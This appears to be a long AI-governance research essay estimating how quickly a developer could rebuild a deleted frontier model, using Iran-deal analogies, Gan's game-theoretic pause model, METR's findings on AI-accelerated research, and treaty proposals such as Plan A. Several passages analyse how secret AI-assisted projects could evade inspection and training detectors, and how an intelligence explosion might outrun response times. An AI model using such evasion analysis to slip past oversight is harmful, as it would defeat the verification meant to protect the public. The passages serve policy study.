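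Much of this judgement goes into finding the recipe, which Model M's developer already has. Software can also replace some of the skill needed, as Karpathy's nanochat does for GPT-2. GPT-2 is tiny, though, and there is no public AI equivalent of the Nth Country Experiment. In an AI version, able newcomers would try to repeat a large training run using a developer's complete records, without contact with its staff. A laboratory could do this with a mid-sized model for far less than a frontier run costs.

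### Newcomers and restarts

The closest evidence comes from laboratories that started late, such as the new companies xAI and DeepSeek, or started again. Meta did the latter in mid-2025, when it reorganised its AI work into a new laboratory after its Llama 4 models disappointed.

| Laboratory | Start | First model near the frontier | Time | Chips | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 months | Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s | researchers from Google, OpenAI and other leading laboratories |
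| DeepSeek | July 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 18 months | about 2,000 H800s for the final run of V3, R1's base model | mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities |
| Meta's new laboratory | mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | about 9 months | one of the world's largest stocks | existing staff and researchers hired from rivals |

The two new companies had to raise money, obtain chips and find a recipe, while a new team at Model M's developer would inherit all three. So 18 to 23 months is probably too long an estimate for that team.

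Nine months may be too short an estimate of reconstitution time, because Meta hired people who had recently trained frontier models elsewhere and who brought much of the tacit knowledge with them. It reportedly offered some of them more than $100 million, which suggests that companies don't expect to get the same skill from published papers, though they may also be paying for talent in general. If an agreement stopped everyone with frontier experience from working on the project, the new team could not acquire the knowledge this way.

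DeepSeek managed with a young team and without many such hires. But its parent, a hedge fund, had been buying chips and using machine learning for years. DeepSeek could also read other laboratories' papers and, if OpenAI's accusation is right, train on the answers of OpenAI's models. The frontier advanced during all three efforts, too, so each laboratory had a harder target than a fixed model like Model M.

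If Model M's developer loses its team but keeps its chips and records and can hire experienced replacements, Meta's nine months, or about 280 days, is a reasonable rough estimate. Losing the team would then add about four months to the 156 days. That is less than the six months it would take to replace all the chips, and far less than the delay if the developer lost its records and had to repeat every experiment.

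### What governments could do about researchers

An agreement could require each laboratory to declare its research projects and the people working on them, and inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts with the records. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper by Aaron Scher that examines more than 20 ways of checking whether a state is obeying restrictions on AI research, but doesn't recommend any particular restriction. The methods include international search warrants, ordinary intelligence work and reviews of training code. An automated reviewer could read the code and refer only suspicious cases to a person, so inspectors from a rival country would see few trade secrets.

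Scher considers whistleblower protection the easiest measure because it needs no new technology. It works best against large projects. If each member of a secret team independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 200 would have about a 2 per cent chance of keeping the secret that year, while a team of ten would have an 82 per cent chance. The true odds of secrecy are probably better, because colleagues influence each other and a government can choose loyal staff and punish leaks.

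The law limits how far a democracy can restrict where experts work and what they publish. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech covers computer source code. Nuclear law is much stricter. It made the Livermore team's own design an official secret as soon as they wrote it, and censors still withhold most of their report. Yet in 1979 the US government failed in court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The case drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

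AI research would be harder to classify because developers use the same methods to build permitted models, and thousands of people outside government already know them. A list of researchers who must report their movements would also be easy to abuse, particularly in countries that already watch their scientists.

If Model M's team moves to permitted AI work, such as safety research or smaller models, inspectors know where the staff are, but the staff stay in practice. If the laboratory dismisses them, their skills may fade, but another company or a foreign government may hire them first. This resembles Nephew's choice between stored centrifuges and a factory for new ones. Keeping the team together under inspection shortens reconstitution time but gives inspectors a better chance of seeing reconstitution begin. It seems the better choice if other employers are willing to hire the staff.

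### AI models as research staff

South Africa's bomb makers grew old, and Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. A trained AI model keeps its skills as long as someone keeps the file, and a developer can run many copies at once. Neither the bomb programmes nor the Iran deal involved anything comparable.

The best evidence of how much such models help is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively credits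 AI assistance with about 80 per cent of it.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models show little sign of a faster pace, and that it becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

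Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but based this on the models it expects to build.

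While METR was working on its review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A laboratory that responded by giving up its best model would still have the previous one, which may also be a capable researcher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

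### Rebuilding with the second-best model

Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to open-ended research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals. Rebuilding Model M requires little of that judgement, because the goal is fixed, the records contain the recipe, and the developer can test whether it has succeeded.

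The retained model cannot make the chips run faster. It can speed up work that now waits for people, such as fixing software, preparing data and checking test results. Let R be the length of the final training run, H the days of work that depend on people, and s the factor by which AI models speed that work up:

T = R + H ÷ s

For Model M, R is 96 days. With the original team, H is the 60 days for post-training and testing. With a new team, H is about 184 days, which is Meta's 280 days minus a 96-day run. These figures are illustrative because part of post-training also waits for chips and Meta's staff already had some help from AI.

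| Reconstitution time for Model M | No AI help | People's work goes twice as fast | People's work goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 156 days | 126 days | 102 days |
| New team | 280 days | 188 days | 114 days |
| Delay from losing the team | 124 days | 62 days | 12 days |

Taking away the whole team delays Model M, but a twofold speed-up halves that delay and a tenfold speed-up cuts it to less than two weeks. METR's factor of two is for overall progress, which also depends on chips, so the speed-up in people's own work may well be greater.

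Running the model takes a small share of the developer's chips. If it sets aside 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for AI researchers, the final run takes one day longer. If it had only 10,000 chips, setting aside 1,000 would make the run take a ninth longer, and few chips would be left for the experiments that AI researchers propose.

AI researchers could also shorten the run by finding better methods. If they double the pace of improvement, the compute needed falls by 9× a year instead of 3×, or by 100× instead of 10×. A developer limited to 10,000 chips could then finish its run on day 458 instead of day 686 in the first case, and on day 277 instead of day 445 in the second. These are probably the largest gains it could expect, because Anthropic achieved its doubled pace with far more chips. A developer with all 100,000 chips would finish only two days sooner by waiting for better methods, even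 if the compute needed fell by 100× a year.

A fully automated laboratory might do better. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that a company could soon run far more AI systems capable of replacing any remote researcher than there are leading human researchers, and that progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They identify two main obstacles, the limited compute for experiments and the months needed to train each new model, and expect better algorithms to reduce both. If they are right, such systems would shorten even Model M's 96-day run, and the time a developer needs to rebuild would depend more on the models it kept than on the chips.

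If the best and second-best models came from the same base model, a developer that deletes the best one has to repeat only the post-training to rebuild it. An agreement that lets a developer keep an older model should therefore include a check that it does not share a base model with the deleted one.

AI systems that do research are also harder for inspectors to notice than human researchers. With their help, a secret project that once needed 200 people might need ten, and on the earlier assumptions its chance of staying secret for a year would rise from 2 per cent to 82 per cent. MIRI's summary describes a program that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. But a model designing experiments or writing code is running rather than being trained, so such a program would raise no alarm until the experiments began.

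Inspectors could ask for records of what the retained model does and rerun a random sample to check them. In another paper that MIRI summarises, Naci Cankaya shows that auditors can reproduce a model's outputs exactly if they know how the developer arranged its hardware and software. Developers would have to log all their use of the model, including confidential work for customers, and inspectors would still need to recognise forbidden research among millions of ordinary programming tasks.

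The alternative is to delete every model that substantially helps with research, which for a leading laboratory could now mean several generations of its products. The laboratory could still use open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months in general ability. If those also become good enough to do the research, restricting a developer's staff and its use of its own older models will add very little to its reconstitution time.

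## How much time is enough

A reconstitution time is long enough if other governments could detect the rebuilding, decide what to do about it and act before the rebuilding was finished:

T > detection + decision + response

The negotiators of the Iran deal chose a reconstitution time of one year because they expected diplomacy and sanctions to take up most of that year.

Model M's developer needs 156 days to rebuild the model if it has kept everything except the weights. Suppose inspectors visit its data centres every 30 days and have an even chance each time of recognising the forbidden training run. By the end of the fourth visit, on day 120, there is a 94 per cent chance that they have caught it. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused country then has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons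 Convention. If the agreement's council orders an inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. Allowing for some delays, two weeks seems realistic for these steps and for governments to decide on a response, which leaves 22 days to act. Governments could cut off a data centre's electricity or bomb it in that time, but sanctions would take far longer. If AI systems made the human work ten times as fast, the developer would finish on day 102, before the fourth visit.

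The decision could also take much longer than two weeks. The council in the MIRI draft initially has two members, the United States and China, and can order an inspection only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, but the training run would continue while the other side decided how to respond.

### Gan's model of a pause

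Gan calculates how much monitoring it would take to deter a country from cheating, and whether countries would be willing to pay for it. In the model, a leading country and a rival six months behind agree to freeze their AI capabilities for three years. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips. Either could secretly resume development, and if the rival did so, the leader would have until the rival caught up to notice and restart its own programme.

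The rival's catch-up time depends, as before, on δ, the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, and on u, the ratio of learning to its own research when the leader stops:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months

In Gan's example, the catch-up time for a rival six months behind is 12 months. Gan's full version also lets research speed up as chips accumulate and models improve. Gan chooses the inputs so that the catch-up time still starts at 12 months.

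Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if it cheats but the other side finds out in time and the race resumes. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p). This is less than 2.5 once p is above 32 per cent, so monitoring doesn't have to be close to perfect to deter cheating.

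Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a cheating country, and w the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

The quantity ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the amount of monitoring the countries need.

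Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the cost at 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperation than from a race, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research doubles every year as a result, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

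These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from an example by the AI Futures Project. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Gan also tried a version in which a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. In that version, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating until six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

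Gan's finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the dates. In every variant where the window started above zero, it was shorter by month 24.

Deterring a cheat is also a weaker goal than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent over a 12-month window would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The 68 per cent risk may be acceptable if the worst result is a rival with a temporary lead, but not if the rebuilt model could help someone start a pandemic.

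### Rivals with equal resources

In Gan's main example, the rival has far less compute than the leader and makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from others. A developer that has deleted a model, however, still has its chips, staff and records and does not need to learn from anyone. It is more like another rival in Gan's paper, which is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. That rival catches up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for.

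Gan does not discuss deleted models, so treating the two cases as alike is an inference. Model M's developer already knows the recipe, but it also has to wait for a training run and 60 days of post-training and testing, which Gan's model does not include. The two estimates are close, at 4.4 months for the rival and 5.1 months for Model M.

The table shows how both would change if compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes. The figures in brackets, calculated with Gan's formula, are the findings per month that would deter cheating. The most that either country would pay for is 0.056 findings per month.

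| Time into the pause | Gan's main rival | Rival with equal compute | Model M's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 months (0.032) | 4.4 months (0.086) | 5.1 months (0.075) |
| 12 months | 8.6 months (0.044) | 2.4 months (0.162) | 2.8 months (0.139) |
| 24 months | 5.7 months (0.067) | 1.2 months (0.313) | 2.2 months (0.177) |

On these assumptions, an agreement that removed only the weights of Model M would not be worth its monitoring cost even on the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with the equal-compute rival could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

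If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead at once, so no amount of monitoring can deter it if being ahead is all that matters. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement would hold at the baseline cost. If it took 12 months, cooperation could last until month 12.4, and if it took 18 months, until month 22.8. Negotiators of a joint deletion would therefore need to judge how much harm or advantage a few months of sole possession could bring, which may be very little for a model that is mainly useful for business.

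Gan also assumes that the honest country can restart its own programme at once. A one-month delay would end cooperation at month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and a two-month delay would end it at month 10.9. After a joint deletion, the honest country would first have to rebuild its model, which takes about five months. Adding that to the 6.89 months gives slightly over 12 months, longer than even the slower rival in the main example needs on the first day. This is another form of Schelling's rebuilding race, and to avoid it governments need a response that stops the other side's training run.

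### What the proposals ask for

Proposals for AI agreements contain very different lengths of time, partly because they are timing different things.

| Proposal | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A September 2026 proposal for a pause modelled on the Iran deal | two to three years | Getting from the best permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Notice before a country leaves |
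| Finke | four months | Notice before a country leaves |
| Plan A, by the AI Futures Project | more than a decade | A secret project reaching an intelligence explosion with hidden chips |

The September 2026 proposal would permit an AI model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or could help someone carry out a biological attack. The proposal aims for a true time of at least a year so that slow institutions can react, and acknowledges that a year is somewhat arbitrary. The extra one or two years are a safety margin, because AI progress speeds itself up and is therefore harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The proposal argues that it is better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months.

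The author also thinks that AI is only one to two years from full self-improvement, so existing models already break the proposed limit. Their gut instinct is to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deleting a model delays full self-improvement by at most the model's reconstitution time. If GPT-6 resembles Model M, that is about five months, which would make the total 1.4 to 2.4 years. The delay would probably be shorter, because a team that wanted a dangerous model would have little reason to rebuild GPT-6 if it could go straight to something stronger.

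The proposal would also lengthen the time by limiting chips. Its author suggests that a pause with GPT-6 as the best permitted model might be about as safe as one that permits only the weaker Fable 5.0 but allows twice as many chips. Both limits could be tightened later. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the agreement's authority could order the destruction of the best permitted model and fall back to the one before. If someone released a powerful open-weight model, the authority could cut the number of chips that anyone may hold. Tightening the limits as conditions change is sensible, but a country would have to accept in advance that it may lose models its economy has come to depend on, through no fault of its own.

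Scher and colleagues set no target for breakout time, only limits on training runs and on chips outside monitored sites. A country that wants to leave the agreement has 12 months to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them, while the other members watch. After that, it could still face cyberattacks or military strikes if it tries to build superintelligence.

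A year's notice would not by itself stop a developer like Model M's, which needs only 156 days. The notice works because inspectors stay during the year and the chips are gone at the end of it. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country might refuse, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

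Finke bases a four-month notice period on the risk that a country outside the agreement overtakes its members. If such a country bought enough chips to match them and started building a data centre, the members would want to be free of the agreement before the data centre was finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A four-month notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that political scientists have studied.

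A long notice period protects members from each other but leaves them more exposed to outsiders than a short one would. A government that began rebuilding Model M on the day it gave four months' notice would have the model 34 days after leaving. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably tell in advance that an outsider is acquiring chips. If they tracked chip sales as closely as Scher and colleagues propose, they would get much earlier warning and could accept the longer notice period.

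Finke also notes that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months of a fixed-term agreement preparing to restart, so their reconstitution time may be shortest just when the agreement ends.

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would find 98.5 per cent of the chips. He estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. He also expects training to become so cheap within a few decades that academic hardware will be enough to train a dangerous model, making such deals impossible to check.

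Meanwhile, Plan A lets AI improve, mainly by adding chips and much less by improving algorithms, because governments can take chips away later but cannot make anyone unlearn an algorithm. RAND, an American research organisation, counts algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI, and a hidden project could immediately use any that were published. The plan is also meant to be reversible. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal broke down, the chips added since it began would be destroyed, for instance through kill switches that the rival controls.

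Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the analysis of automated AI research discussed earlier, thinks this is the plan's weak point. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A commenter on the post replied that some steps take time however many chips there are. Model M partly supports this, because with 100 times the chips its training run would take a day, but post-training and testing would still take 60 days. To reach Davidson's speeds, AI systems would also have to do nearly all of the post-training and testing work.

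Davidson mainly worries that governments would not go through with the destruction. The United States would place its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would place its own in Canada. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American chips, but it would then lose its own. Fear of retaliation, which is supposed to prevent attacks in nuclear deterrence, would here stop the honest side from enforcing the deal. Enforcement would also require destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would mean most of the physical economy. The cheating country might also have copied its weights elsewhere before the strike.

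The alternative is to cap the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Davidson leans towards starting that way, while conceding that better algorithms would leak to hidden projects. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that strict limits on chips could often gain 15 to 30 years. Which approach is better depends largely on whether governments would really destroy the chips. If they would, countries under Plan A would need a long time to rebuild their AI capability after the agreement broke down. Otherwise they could rebuild it very quickly, and the limit on chips looks safer.

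*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that Plan A explains at length how governments would see and destroy each other's chips but hardly explains how they would make decisions, which is the middle part of the test. If chips grew as fast as in Davidson's calculation, a few days of argument about whether a violation had occurred could use up all the time available to respond.

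### What each surrendered asset buys

The time to rebuild Model M depends on what its developer gives up besides the weights. The next table combines the earlier estimates for chips, records, staff and better methods. It assumes that all other developers stop as well, that AI systems don't speed up the work, and that the developer starts rebuilding at once. The third column shows the total a year after the deletion if training and the experiments before it need a third as much compute by then.

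| Given up besides the weights | Total on the first day | Total a year later | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 156 days | 92 days | Until someone releases an equally good open-weight model |
| The team | 280 days (+124) | 216 days | Until the developer hires experienced people, or AI systems can replace them |
| Records, and it repeats a fifth of the experiments | 330 days (+174) | 150 days | Until a copy turns up or others publish the methods |
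| All its chips, and it can buy replacements | 336 days (+180) | 272 days | Until about six months after it orders new chips |
| Nine-tenths of its chips, with no replacements | 1,025 days (+869) | 382 days | As long as the limit holds and keeps shrinking |
| Nine-tenths of its chips, and everyone stops AI research | 1,025 days (+869) | 1,025 days | As long as both restrictions hold |

If the developer gives up only Model M, none of these surrenders adds to the time it needs to regain general ability, because it can download an equally good model within 93 days.

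If the others do stop, the smallest useful target might be the 6.89 months from Gan's example, or about 210 days. Giving up only the weights is never enough to reach it. Giving up any one of the team, the records or the chips is enough on the first day. A year later, giving up the records is no longer enough, and giving up the team exceeds the target by only six days. A developer that gave up its chips but can buy new ones would still need 272 days.

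The minimum in the September 2026 proposal is two years, or 730 days. Only the last two rows meet this minimum on the first day, and only the last row still meets it a year later. A developer with a tenth of its chips could also wait for better methods and, if methods improve threefold a year, finish after about 746 days, barely over the minimum. An agreement with a two-year target therefore needs a deep cut in chips and either restrictions on research or a chip limit that falls by two-thirds every year.

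Inspectors can count chips. The gains from records and staff are real but much harder to check, so negotiators would be unwise to rely on them.

Taking away nine-tenths of a leading developer's chips would harm everyone else who uses them, because it would end most of the developer's business, including uses that nobody objects to. A government might accept this harm for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but it is hard to imagine one accepting it for a slightly better programming assistant.

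### Precision, secrets and leverage

One objection to setting any target is that the estimates are less precise than they look. Those for Iran differed by a factor of four, and those for Model M are even less certain. If the compute needed fell 20-fold a year instead of threefold, the 382 days in the fifth row of the table would become 108.

A rough estimate is still useful if its whole range lies on one side of the target. Giving up only the weights takes 102 to 156 days to reverse, depending on how much AI systems help, and that is well under the target of 210 days. Losing nine-tenths of the chips while research stops adds years, even if the estimate is off by a factor of two. Estimates are least useful when they fall close to the target, as the team's 216 days does. For those cases, negotiators can add a safety margin, as the September 2026 proposal does, though even a threefold margin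 would not have covered the spread of estimates for Iran. They can also publish the assumptions behind each estimate so that others can redo it when an assumption changes.

Inspections may also give away secrets. To estimate how fast a developer could rebuild, an inspector would want to know how many chips it has, how long the original run took and what its records contain. A rival would want the same information, and could use the records to train a copy of the model. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. Their draft requires inspectors to protect secrets, but it also bars the agreement's technical body from withholding any information from the United States or China, the two countries most likely to misuse it. Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, so a country that also worried about leaks would pay for less monitoring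 than in the model, and cooperation would end earlier.

Plan A proposes making frontier research public, so that there is little left to steal. That removes one obstacle to inspection, but it also gives every country the methods, and Davidson expects China in particular to catch up as a result. For a deleted model, it seems better to keep inspectors away from the records and let them count chips. Their estimate would be less exact, because they would have to assume that the developer still has a complete recipe. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated time will be too short, which is the safe direction for an error.

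The last objection is that parties would want to keep their reconstitution time short as a source of leverage, as Iran did with its breakout time. A country that could rebuild its best model in five months could threaten to do so whenever it wanted something. It would also have a defensible reason to stay ready, because its rival might be doing the same.

Plan A allows some of this. Countries would each store a reserve of chips that their rivals could not destroy, roughly matching what they held before the deal. According to Davidson, the United States would have about 80 per cent of this reserve and China 8 per cent. No country would be helpless if the deal collapsed, but the United States would have a large head start in any race that followed. China would have good reason to object, and to build up its own reserve in secret.

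An agreement can weaken a country's threat to leave and rebuild by making rebuilding slow and easy to detect. If rebuilding takes two years and starts with a large purchase of chips, other governments have time to see whether the country will go through with it. It also helps if countries give up comparable amounts, so that none gains by leaving first. Some leverage will remain, because a country that has built a model once knows that it can build it again. Negotiators have to choose how long rebuilding should take, and the parties with the most chips have the most to lose if that time is long.
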